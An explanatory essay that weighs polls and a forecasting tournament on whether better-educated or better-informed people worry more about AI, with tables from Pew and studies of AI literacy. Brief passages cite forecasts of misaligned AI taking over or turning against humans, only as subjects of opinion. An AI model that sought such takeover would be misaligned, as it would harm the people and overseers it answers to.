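# Expertise and Worry about AI: What the Link Between Them Does and Does Not Show

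## Two findings, two arguments, and what was measured

For several years, pollsters and forecasting researchers have asked people how much they fear what artificial intelligence (AI) will do and compared the answers of different groups. Two of their findings are most relevant to whether better-informed people worry more.

In some polls, people with more schooling rate the risks of AI higher. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 61% of those with a postgraduate degree rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, compared with 51% of those with a high school diploma or less.

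In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters were people who had scored near the top in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so. The organisers counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 living people as extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

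### Four kinds of expertise

The poll sorted people by schooling, while the tournament sorted them by occupation and past success at prediction. These traits are only loosely related. For example, a hospital pharmacist might have a doctorate but have read almost nothing about AI, never worked on it, and never entered a forecasting contest.

Schooling here means the highest qualification a person holds. Pew uses four bands, from "high school or less" to "postgraduate". Pollsters can collect it with one question, which makes it a convenient stand-in for expertise, but it doesn't show what someone studied. Ruth is in the same top band as people with doctorates in machine learning.

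Knowledge of AI is what a person understands about how the systems work and what they can do. Pew's nearest question asks how much people have heard or read about AI. Kennedy and colleagues found that 60% of postgraduates had heard or read "a lot", against 38% of those with a high school diploma or less. Exposure therefore rises with schooling, but four in ten postgraduates, like Ruth, had not heard or read a lot. The question also measures self-reported exposure rather than understanding. Someone who has seen a hundred headlines and someone who has trained a model can both truthfully answer "a lot", and only a test with right and wrong answers would tell them apart.

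Whether someone does AI research depends on their job. The tournament's organisers had two analysts classify applicants by their publications and work history, and brought in a third rater when the two disagreed. People who build or study AI systems know better than most what those systems can do now and where they fail. Whether AI could kill nearly everyone depends on that, and also on how governments, armies and public health services would respond. A machine-learning researcher may know no more about those responses than Ruth does, and Ruth may know more about how public health services would respond.

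Unlike the other kinds of expertise, skill at forecasting is defined by results. Someone has it if the probabilities they gave in the past fit what then happened, whatever their degrees or job. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament's organisers credited superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons", which in practice means two years or less. Nobody has a scored record of forecasts about 2100. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Tetlock is the psychologist whose work established that superforecasters exist. Treating superforecasters as authorities on extinction assumes that a skill proved on two-year questions carries over to eighty-year ones, which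 may be true but can't be shown from the record so far.

The institute described the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". That phrase leaves open which group's claim should count for more.

### Three kinds of worry

Worry about AI can be a general mood, which Pew has measured every year since 2021 by asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 52% were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The question doesn't mention a specific harm or date. It also measures only the balance between concern and excitement, so a person with great hopes and great fears gives the same answer as a person with a little of each.

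Worry can also be measured as a rating of risk. Pew asked people to rate the risks of AI for society from very low to very high, and 57% chose high or very high. The scale has no units, and respondents decide for themselves which risks they are rating, so the answer is less of a factual judgement than it sounds. Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27% of them, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. That 17% is about one in ten of all adults, and it includes people whose complaint was that regulation is too slow. Most people who call the risks of AI high are therefore thinking of something other than extinction.

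Worry can also be expressed as a probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date, as in the tournament. Two people can compare their probabilities to see how much they disagree, and anyone who lives to see that date can score the forecasts.

Some questions about catastrophe don't ask for a probability. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in two hundred could reasonably be very concerned, given what is at stake, so this doesn't show that 73% think extinction fairly likely. For example, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, yet when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among ways of averting existential risks, they gave AI the largest share.

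Psychologists distinguished feelings about a hazard from judgements of its size long before pollsters asked the public about chatbots. In *Worry and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) treated worry as an emotional reaction and perceived risk as a more intellectual judgement. He found only a weak correlation between the two, even when they concerned the same hazard.

People's ratings of AI's risks and their feelings about AI can point in opposite directions. In Pew's 2025 survey, postgraduates were more likely than the least educated to rate the risks as high (61% to 51%) but less likely to feel more concerned than excited (43% to 54%). The same people answered both questions in the same week, so a journalist could accurately report either that educated Americans worry more about AI or that they worry less. Ruth, for example, rates the risks as high because she pictures young pharmacists who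 can no longer check a dose in their heads, but she is still more excited than concerned because she expects better medicines. She puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at one in a hundred thousand.

### Median, credence, and correlation versus cause

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 60%, the median is 1%, while the average is a little over 14%. A median of 3% among AI experts therefore means that about half gave 3% or less and about half gave 3% or more. It does not show how widely their answers differed. The confidence intervals that the organisers gave with their medians do not show this either. They show how precisely the organisers estimated each median, not how unsure each forecaster was.

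Credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is, as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as rolling a six on a fair die has a credence of about 0.17 in rain. The term is useful because Ruth and each expert have their own credence in extinction, even though there may be no agreed probability of it.

Two things are correlated when they tend to vary together, but that alone does not mean that one causes the other. People who own reading glasses tend to have more grey hair, for example, because both become more common with age.

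The health-research advocacy group Research!America polled US adults with Zogby Analytics four times between August 2023 and January 2026. The share who called AI a risk rather than a benefit grew among men and women, and among graduates and non-graduates. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* attributes the change to people "becoming more informed". That may be right, but much else happened in those years, and Pew's figures do not fit this explanation well. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, while the share more concerned than excited fell from 52% to 50%. In Research!America's own polls, graduates were more likely than non-graduates to say that AI was a benefit to them. Worry could also lead people to become more informed, if those frightened by a news story then read more about AI.

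### The two arguments

Each finding supports an argument about how worried everyone else should be. The first runs from knowledge:

1. People who know more about AI worry more about it.
2. People who know more about a subject are likelier to be right about it.
3. So worry about AI is warranted.

The second runs from skill at forecasting:

1. The best forecasters worry less about AI than the experts do.
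2. The best forecasters are likelier to be right about the future.
3. So worry about AI is overdone.

The two arguments have the same form. Each starts from the attitude of a group that is good at something and concludes that everyone should share it. But one concludes that people should worry about AI and the other that they worry too much. These conclusions can't both be true, so the form of the argument can't settle the matter by itself.

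Both arguments could be right if "worry" means something different in each. A person might think that the public should take the loss of human skills more seriously, and also that 3% is too high an estimate of the chance of extinction. This is a real possibility because the argument from knowledge usually rests on moods and ratings, and the argument from forecasting usually rests on probabilities.

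People argue in both ways. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could "grow" nuclear bombs without understanding them, while two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warned of dangerous radiation. The example relies partly on the scientists' eminence and partly on a reason for worry, which is that the builders do not understand what they have built. Readers can weigh that reason regardless of who holds it.

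The argument from forecasting appears in nearly pure form in TeddyW's *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* (2023), a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about catastrophic risk. TeddyW quotes the two medians, giving the experts' as 3.9% where the organisers have 3%, and adds that Tetlock's earlier work showed superforecasters to be significantly better at prediction than domain experts. The post concludes, "We should all revise our views on AI xrisk." Replies disputed the premises. One commenter pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, which in September 2022 had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. Takeover is a broader event than extinction, so this estimate is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it does make it hard to say flatly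 that the best forecasters are unworried.

People who know more about AI do not always worry more about it. Pew Research Center (2025) asked AI experts and the public the same questions and found that 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 56% of the public. The experts were slightly more concerned about inaccurate information, at 70% to 66%. Results on education are also mixed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll in which 32% of college graduates and 29% of all adults expected AI to do the economy more harm than good, a gap that chance could easily produce among 1,604 people. A June 2026 poll covered by the Columbia Gorge News found that voters with less education were more concerned about losing their own jobs to AI.

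Both arguments also leave out a step. A group that is "likelier to be right" than others can still be wrong. And a low probability doesn't show that worry is "overdone" without a standard for how much worry a given probability deserves. For example, a 0.38% chance of extinction is about one in 260, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

The tournament's results also did not support the claim that the best forecasters are more likely to be right than the experts, at least in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 38 of the tournament's near-term questions, all of which had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and domain experts equally accurate overall.

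## Schooling: does worry rise with education?

Few polls test knowledge of AI, so those who argue that better-informed people worry more about it usually rely on the education gradient, which is the change in a survey answer from the least to the most educated respondents. If they are right, the answers to most questions about worry should show it rising with each level of education.

Pew's June 2025 survey is a good source for this question because Kennedy and colleagues published the full spread of answers for four levels of schooling, each with a large sample: 1,458 people with a high school diploma or less, 1,452 with some college, 1,213 college graduates and 887 postgraduates. The table gives percentages of each group. The rows marked "with a view" exclude people who answered "not sure".

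| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | High school or less | Some college | College graduate | Postgraduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate AI's risks for society as high | 51 | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Not sure about the risks | 17 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Rate the risks as high, among those with a view | 62 | 67 | 65 | 65 |
| Rate AI's benefits for society as high | 20 | 23 | 32 | 33 |
| Not sure about the benefits | 22 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
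| Rate the benefits as high, among those with a view | 26 | 27 | 35 | 35 |
| More concerned than excited | 54 | 53 | 46 | 43 |

The share of people who rate AI's risks as high rises between those who stopped at high school and those with some college, then stays level. If learning produced the worry, we would expect the share to keep rising with further education. The share who are more concerned than excited about AI is 53% or 54% among people without a degree, whether or not they attended college, and falls to 46% among college graduates and 43% among postgraduates. Ratings of AI's benefits also change between people without a degree and those with one.

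The gaps between postgraduates and the least schooled, ten points on risk and eleven on mood, are too large for chance to explain easily. Pew puts the margin of error at 3.6 points for postgraduates and 3.0 points for the least schooled, so the margin on the gap between them is about 4.7 points (√(3.6² + 3.0²)).

### The people who were not sure

When Pew asked people to rate the risks of AI, 17% of those with the least education answered "not sure", compared with 5% of postgraduates. Few in either group rated the risks as low (7% and 5%, respectively). So the least educated were no more reassured about AI than postgraduates, but more of them had no view.

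Among people who gave a rating, 65% of postgraduates rated the risks as high (61 ÷ (61 + 28 + 5)), compared with 62% of the least schooled (51 ÷ (51 + 24 + 7)). The ten-point gap shrinks to about three points, which is within the margin of error, and people with some college are now the most likely to rate the risks as high.

This calculation assumes that the unsure people in each band would have split the same way as everyone else in it, which nobody can check. If all the unsure people in the least schooled band leaned towards "high", that band would reach 68% and the gradient would reverse. If none of them did, the band would stay at 51%. Someone defending the argument from knowledge could also reply that being unsure is a way of worrying less, and that learning about AI turns "not sure" into "high". The survey can't rule this out, because Pew questioned each person at only one level of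 schooling. But this would mean only that schooling leads people to form an opinion about AI's risks, since the opinions of those who have one are much the same at every level.

Pew also asked whether people wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Among postgraduates, 69% did, compared with 51% of the least educated, who were again about twice as likely to be unsure (31% to 16%). Among people with a view, the gap in wanting more control falls from eighteen points to seven. Age also complicates the comparison, since 32% of people aged 65 and over were unsure, compared with 12% of those under 30.

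The gap on benefits holds up better, at thirteen points in the raw figures and still nine or ten among people with a view. Pew's question about mood offered three answers, none of them "not sure", so its eleven-point gap needs no such correction. The firmest result in the survey is therefore that people with degrees expect more good from AI. Kennedy and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about particular uses. For example, 85% of postgraduates thought AI should have at least a small role in developing new medicines, against 52% of the least schooled. Similar shares of postgraduates (22%) and the least schooled (23%) said that people had made AI out to be a bigger deal than it is.

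### Concern and excitement, asked separately

Graduates may score lower on Pew's mood question because they are less concerned than other people, or because they are equally concerned but more excited. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 US adults about concern and excitement in separate questions, and its tables compare people with and without a four-year college degree.

Graduates were both more concerned and more excited about AI than non-graduates. Of graduates, 86% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 77% of non-graduates, and 43% were very or somewhat excited, compared with 31%. Graduates' lead in excitement is larger than their lead in concern, which explains how Pew could find them leaning towards excitement while other pollsters find them more concerned.

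Graduates were more concerned than non-graduates almost entirely because more of them chose "somewhat concerned" (47% to 39%). Nearly equal shares were very concerned (39% of graduates and 38% of non-graduates). The interviewers did not offer "not sure", and almost nobody volunteered it, so those answers can't affect the comparison much. People with no particular view of AI had to pick one of four levels of concern, and non-graduates were twice as likely to pick "not concerned at all" (10% to 5%).

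In the same interviews, non-graduates were more pessimistic than graduates on some questions. When asked about their day-to-day lives, 58% of non-graduates said AI would do more harm than good, compared with 51% of graduates. On health care the figures were 47% and 39%, and on education both were 64%. The poll's margin of error is 3.3 points overall, or roughly five to seven points on a gap between graduates and non-graduates, so graduates' nine-point lead in general concern is probably real and the seven-point gap on daily life is borderline.

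The graduates, who were more concerned about AI, were also more likely to want it regulated more. About 80% of them thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-graduates. This may be the clearest practical sense in which more educated Americans worry more, though people can want stricter rules for a technology and still expect to benefit from it.

### Jobs

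Pollsters have asked about job loss more often than any other worry about AI. The wording of the question matters a good deal, because a person can expect AI to destroy jobs in general without expecting to lose their own.

Schooling makes little difference when people are asked about AI's effect on the country. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of graduates and 68% of others expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, a gap that could be due to chance. In June 2026, the market research company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, all of them in work or on the margins of the workforce. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) reports that 67% thought AI would make the experience of workers worse, by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, and 30% thought it would make it better. The majority view was consistent across education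 levels, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026).

The same workers' expectations for their own jobs differed sharply by education. Nearly half of those with a college degree believed that AI would help them with some tasks and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. In the survey as a whole, only 6% said that AI would replace their job, and another 24% thought it would make the job harder or less satisfying.

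In the Quinnipiac poll, whether worry about one's own job rises with education depends on which answers count as worry. The pollsters asked employed adults how concerned they were that AI might make their job obsolete. If only "very concerned" counts, worry falls with schooling, from 12% of non-graduates to 7% of graduates. If "somewhat concerned" counts too, the figure is 30% in both groups. If every answer except "not concerned at all" counts, worry rises with schooling, from 47% to 59%. Graduates are more likely to choose the middle answers, while people without degrees are more likely to choose one end of the scale or the other.

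The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reported slightly more worry among less educated voters, whereas the argument from knowledge requires worry to rise with education. The polling firm Noble Predictive Insights questioned 2,585 registered voters in early June. About 36% of all respondents were very concerned about AI replacing them at work, compared with about 40% of those with a high school education or less. Some respondents may have been thinking of other people's jobs, since 72% of voters aged 65 and over reported concern and many people of that age have retired. The Center Square's description of the answers by age refers to respondents' jobs "or those of others in the community".

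Press accounts of another June 2026 poll, by Reuters and Ipsos, disagree about education. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans feared AI would put them or someone in their household out of work, and that this fear varied little by age, gender or education. Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* covered the same poll but described college graduates as "the most worried about AI stealing their jobs". The tables that Ipsos (2026) published for the 4,531 respondents break the results down by party but not by education, so they do not support Gadget Review's description. Reuters is the more reliable source because it ran the poll with Ipsos, but its article also contains an error. It said that 37% did not worry about this "at all", while the Ipsos table shows 15% who were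 not at all concerned and 22% who were not very concerned.

Gadget Review seems to have inferred from party that graduates are more worried, since Democrats were more worried than Republicans and attract more graduates. This inference is weak. Suppose that 55% of graduates are Democrats and 45% Republicans, with the proportions reversed for everyone else. If only party affected worry, 54.7% of graduates and 53.3% of everyone else would be worried. The fourteen-point gap between the parties would produce a gap of only 1.4 points between education groups, too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

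People who commented on these polls offered explanations that fit the trend in their own poll, but neither poll measured how well respondents understood AI. Mike Noble, whose firm ran the Center Square survey, thought people with less education were more concerned because they were less "plugged in", and that companies should teach them what AI can do for them. Gadget Review's writer thought people who understand AI's capabilities better fear it more.

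### What else differs between the more and less schooled

People with different amounts of schooling also differ in age, income, politics and the work they do, and any of these, rather than schooling itself, might explain a link between education and worry. Researchers usually control for such traits by comparing people who differ in schooling but are alike in these other ways. The education tables from Pew and Quinnipiac sort people by only one trait at a time, so they don't control for the others.

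Pew weights its sample, but this doesn't control for differences between education groups. Weighting counts some respondents for more and others for less, so that the sample matches the census on traits such as education by age and education by gender. This makes the postgraduates in the survey resemble American postgraduates in general, but any real difference in age or gender between them and people who left school at eighteen remains in the figures.

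The calculation used above for party gives a rough idea of how much each trait could matter. It multiplies the difference in concern between two groups by the difference in one group's share of each education band. In Pew's survey, 55% of women and 45% of men were more concerned than excited. Even if women made up 55% of one band and 45% of another, that would account for only one point of the eleven between the top and bottom bands. The share who were more concerned than excited was nine points higher among people aged 65 and over than among those under 30, so a band would need a very different age profile to shift its figure by more than a point or two. Party could explain almost none of the gap, since 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The calculation is crude because it assumes that each trait works separately and has the same effect at every level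 of schooling, but age, gender and party are unlikely to explain most of the gap between education bands.

Party could matter more in later polls. In March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. In a May 2026 survey of 2,058 adults by CBS News (2026), 78% of liberals and 56% of conservatives expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. As the parties move apart on AI, differences in worry between education levels will increasingly reflect political loyalty as well, and this may happen differently in countries where education and voting are related in other ways. All the polls discussed here sampled Americans.

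The effect of age also varies between polls. Quinnipiac found the youngest adults the most pessimistic about job opportunities, with 81% of those born from 1997 onwards expecting a decrease, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Two months later CBS News found the reverse, with 57% of people under 30 expecting fewer jobs, compared with 70% of those aged 45 to 64. Park found almost no difference in June between adults under 30 (73%) and those aged 50 to 64 (72%), though Pew's question was about the next twenty years. Opinion has also changed quickly within age groups. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% in June 2025 to 55% a year later. The 2025 results by education may therefore already be out of date.

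Income and occupation are harder to separate from schooling, because schooling helps to determine both. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 60% of people in households earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% in households earning above $200,000. That gap is far wider than the one between graduates and non-graduates. Similarly, in a Fox News poll of voters, 54% of those with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of voters overall. In the same poll, 60% of women without a degree had an unfavourable view, but that figure combines gender and schooling, so it can't show how much either contributes.

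Worry can differ by occupation even where it doesn't differ by education. Among employed people in the Quinnipiac poll, white-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to be very or somewhat concerned about their own jobs (32% to 22%), though graduates and non-graduates were level. AI that drafts documents is a more obvious threat to a paralegal than to a roofer, whatever their education.

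How often people use AI may matter most. In Pew's survey, 62% of those who interacted with AI less than several times a week were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those who did so several times a day. Among the least schooled, 51% were in the less frequent group, compared with 21% of postgraduates. By the same calculation, differences in use could account for about six of the eleven points in the mood gap. That doesn't show that using AI calms people, since people who dislike it may avoid it.

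Whether to control for income, occupation and AI use depends on the question. They are partly results of schooling, so controlling for them removes part of schooling's effect on attitudes. But the argument from knowledge works only if more educated people worry more because they understand something others don't, not because schooling led them to different jobs or incomes. A well-paid consultant who expects AI to make her richer and a warehouse worker who expects it to cost him his shifts may both be right about their own prospects, but a third person could learn very little from their different moods about what AI will do to society.

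### Which worries rise with schooling

Worry about AI rises with education when the concern is mild or general. Americans with a degree are more likely than those without one to have at least some concern about AI, to want it regulated, and to have any view of its risks. But intense concern was equally common in both groups in the March 2026 figures, and the claim that worry rises with education is close to false for the national job market. People with less education are more worried when asked about their overall balance of fear and hope, or about what AI will do in people's daily lives. So the first premise of the argument from knowledge, read as a claim about schooling, holds only for some questions.

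Polls by education offer little help in judging whether worry about AI catastrophe rises with schooling. The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll result on human survival covers all adults together, so it could hide a rise or a fall in worry with education. Those who were alarmed also had different dangers in mind. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. It would be unsafe to guess the pattern from answers to other questions, because in the March interviews graduates were more concerned than non-graduates about AI in general but less pessimistic about AI in health care.

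## Knowing about AI and using it

Schooling is a rough stand-in for knowing about AI, and some researchers have measured that knowledge more directly, with tests or self-ratings. A test counts correct answers, while a self-rating records how much people think they know. Pollsters also ask how often people use AI, but using it requires very little knowledge of how it works.

Someone can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Ruth, the hospital pharmacist, might ask a chatbot about drug interactions every morning and tell a pollster that she knows a fair bit about AI, without knowing what training data is. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey of 960 US participants who judged how AI could fail in particular situations. It concludes that people can be competent at using generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, while being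 unaware of harms in how companies develop it.

Each measure could relate to worry for different reasons. Learning how AI works might alarm people because they notice failures that others miss, or calm them because they stop imagining a mind behind the words. People's ratings of their own knowledge also reflect confidence, and confident people may hold stronger opinions in either direction. By using AI, people learn what current products do well and badly, but little about what future systems could do.

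### Tested knowledge

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies of AI literacy, meaning what a person actually knows about AI. The researchers were mainly interested in receptivity, meaning willingness to use AI or to have it do things for other people. They wrote one test of 25 multiple-choice questions and had Claude and ChatGPT draft another of 17. A participant's score was the number of correct answers. One question asked for the first step in a typical machine learning process (collecting data).

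Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI tended to be more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. In an online sample of 301 people, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI would want it more, and all 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers. The table covers five of the team's studies, with correlations calculated from the published test statistics. A negative correlation means that people with lower scores were more receptive.

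| Study by Tully and colleagues | Participants | Questions in test | What counted as receptivity | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 17 | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, chosen to resemble the population | 25 | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −0.32 |
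| 5 | 1,000 people on the survey site Prolific | 17 | General readiness to adopt AI products | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 25 | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | −0.19 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. Test scores therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in receptivity in Study 4 and half of one percent in Study 5. In Study 4, someone who got five more questions right leaned about half a point further towards the human on a seven-point scale.

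Tully and colleagues think people who know little about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program predicts whether a joke is funny may suppose that it has a sense of humour, and be more impressed than someone who knows that it matches patterns in data. In Studies 4 and 5, people who scored lower on knowledge of AI agreed more that it seemed magical, and in Study 5 they also reported more awe. In Study 7, the researchers gave 1,006 people one of two types of task. Lower scorers were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while higher scorers were keener on it for tasks such as checking facts. A general liking for technology among lower scorers would not produce that reversal. But the researchers measured knowledge rather than changing it, so they could not show that teaching people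 about AI would make them less receptive.

Study 5 is the most relevant to worry because Tully and colleagues also asked its participants how much they feared AI's effect on humanity. The four statements concerned people losing their humanity, AI turning against humans, humans becoming obsolete, and people losing the ability to connect with each other. People with lower scores on the 17 questions tended to be more afraid, but the relationship was weak. Five more correct answers went with a fear rating about 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale, and scores accounted for about 1% of the differences in fear. Even so, the result is evidence against the first premise of the argument from knowledge.

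People who knew less about AI were more afraid of it and thought it less capable, but they were slightly keener to adopt it. When Tully and colleagues compared people with similar levels of fear and similar views of AI's abilities, the link between low knowledge scores and willingness to use AI grew stronger, as one would expect if fear or doubt were discouraging some of the less knowledgeable. Market research could therefore find that people want a product even when polls find that the same people fear it.

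The tests cover some subjects better than others. The 25-question version includes items on payment-card security and health privacy law, which are only loosely related to how AI works. On the 17-question version, the correct answer to how people program AI systems is "by computer code", and "using data" is marked wrong. A machine-learning researcher might well choose "using data", since modern systems get most of their behaviour from training data. The claim that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, which Yudkowsky and Soares give as a reason for alarm, depends on this point. Neither test covers the arguments that AI could escape human control, so a high scorer may never have encountered them.

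Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data from Study 3. The overall result held up under several statistical methods, but it came mostly from image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. Between 65% and 78% of participants had not used each of these in the past six months. As scores rose from two standard deviations below average to two above, the predicted chance of not having used such a tool rose from 50% to 82%. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the statistical significance of this smaller link depended on which other traits the analysis controlled for.

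Careless answering could explain part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random gets few test questions right and, since "never" is only one of five answers, usually claims to have used tools that most people haven't tried. Tully and colleagues turned away participants who failed an attention check at the start, which would have caught some careless answerers but probably not all. Study 3 is therefore weak evidence that knowing less about AI makes people use it more. The other studies measured receptivity in different ways and don't depend on Study 3.

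### Self-rated knowledge

Many researchers simply ask people how much they know about AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, used one question with five possible answers, from "I know nothing about AI" to "I know a lot about AI". Such a question is easy to ask, but two people with the same knowledge can answer it differently if one is more modest.

Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, surveyed 403 people in the US in October 2025. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI and then their concern about 16 possible problems, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). *Study Report*, by Travis M., reports almost no relationship between self-rated knowledge and average concern across the 16 problems (a correlation of −0.06). Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.16 and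 0.04, so a strong link in either direction is unlikely. Travis M. also checked for a curved relationship, in which concern might peak or dip at middling levels of knowledge, and found no such pattern.

The survey provided little evidence about experts because only ten participants called themselves experts, four of whom chose "world class". It is unlikely that 403 people from an online recruitment platform included four world-class AI experts, which illustrates the trouble with self-ratings. Of the 16 problems, participants worried most about misinformation, while superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, came thirteenth. People who were more concerned about one problem tended to be more concerned about all the others, so the average score probably reflects general unease about AI as well as judgements about each problem.

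Travis M. also ran an experiment that didn't rely on self-rated knowledge. It randomly assigned 200 participants to read a one-sentence definition of each problem and 203 to read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. Concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, a difference that chance could explain. Travis M. concluded that more detail doesn't meaningfully raise concern, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. If participants' averages typically differed from the mean by about 0.9 points, which is plausible on this scale, the true effect could be anything from zero to about a third of a point. A few paragraphs on each problem also add very little knowledge, especially as 74% of participants already claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI.

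People's confidence in their knowledge of a subject can differ from their scores on a test of it, as research on genetically modified food shows. In 2019, Fernbach and colleagues found that Americans with more extreme opposition to such food scored lower on a test of science and genetics but rated their own understanding of the subject higher. They found a similar pattern in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. In Study 5 by Tully and colleagues, people with lower scores likewise feared AI more. In the Clearer Thinking survey, however, people who feared AI more did not claim to know more about it. These were different people answering different questions, so a proper comparison would need test scores and self-ratings from the same participants.

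### Use, and three explanations for its link with worry

Of the three measures, use has the clearest relationship with worry. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 42% of people who interacted with AI several times a day were more concerned than excited, compared with 45% of those who did so from several times a week to once a day. The share was twenty points higher among people who rarely interacted with AI than among the most frequent users. The share more excited than concerned was 16% among the most frequent users, 13% in the middle group and 4% among the least frequent. Most of the difference is therefore between people who have little contact with AI and everyone else.

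These answers reflect how often people think they interact with AI. Someone whose email filter, bank and map all use AI might say "rarely" because they don't know that. So the question measures awareness as well as use.

Using AI might reassure people. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of students at several institutions, reports that those who used generative AI more had more positive attitudes towards it, and that college students who used it more for programming were slightly less worried. But experience can also make people more cautious. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes pupils who saw the chatbot give false answers in class. Many said they then used it only for subjects where they could check its answers. Any reassurance people gain from using AI would also mostly concern current products. A person who finds a chatbot helpful has learned very little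 about whether a much more powerful system could cause a catastrophe.

Changes over time can't settle whether using AI makes people less concerned about it. The share of Americans who interacted with AI less than several times a week fell from 44% in December 2022 to 38% in June 2025, while the share more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 50%. Even if use explained the whole gap in concern between rare and regular users, a six-point shift in use would have lowered concern by only about one point, which other events could easily have outweighed.

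Alternatively, worried people might avoid AI. *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?*, by Schwesig, Brich and colleagues, found that people's perceptions of AI's risks and opportunities predicted their willingness to use it. We would expect this if worry led people to avoid AI, but people who dislike using it for other reasons might also come to rate it as riskier. According to Kennedy and colleagues, 27% of Americans would not let AI help with their daily activities at all, and their refusal could come from worry.

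Some other trait might affect both use and worry, but age, sex and schooling don't explain much of the link. Older people, women and people with less education all interact with AI less and are more concerned about it. Using rough shares for each group in the adult population, age alone would produce a gap in concern of about two points between the most and least frequent users, sex about one point and schooling about three, compared with an actual gap of twenty.

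Attitudes to technology or to risk are more promising. In Study 3 by Tully and colleagues, people who were more willing to adopt new technology in general had used more AI tools and scored higher on the test. PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* covers work by Borwein and colleagues, who sought to explain women's greater scepticism about AI by people's attitudes and exposure to risk. Someone who dislikes taking chances might both avoid chatbots and worry about them, without either causing the other.

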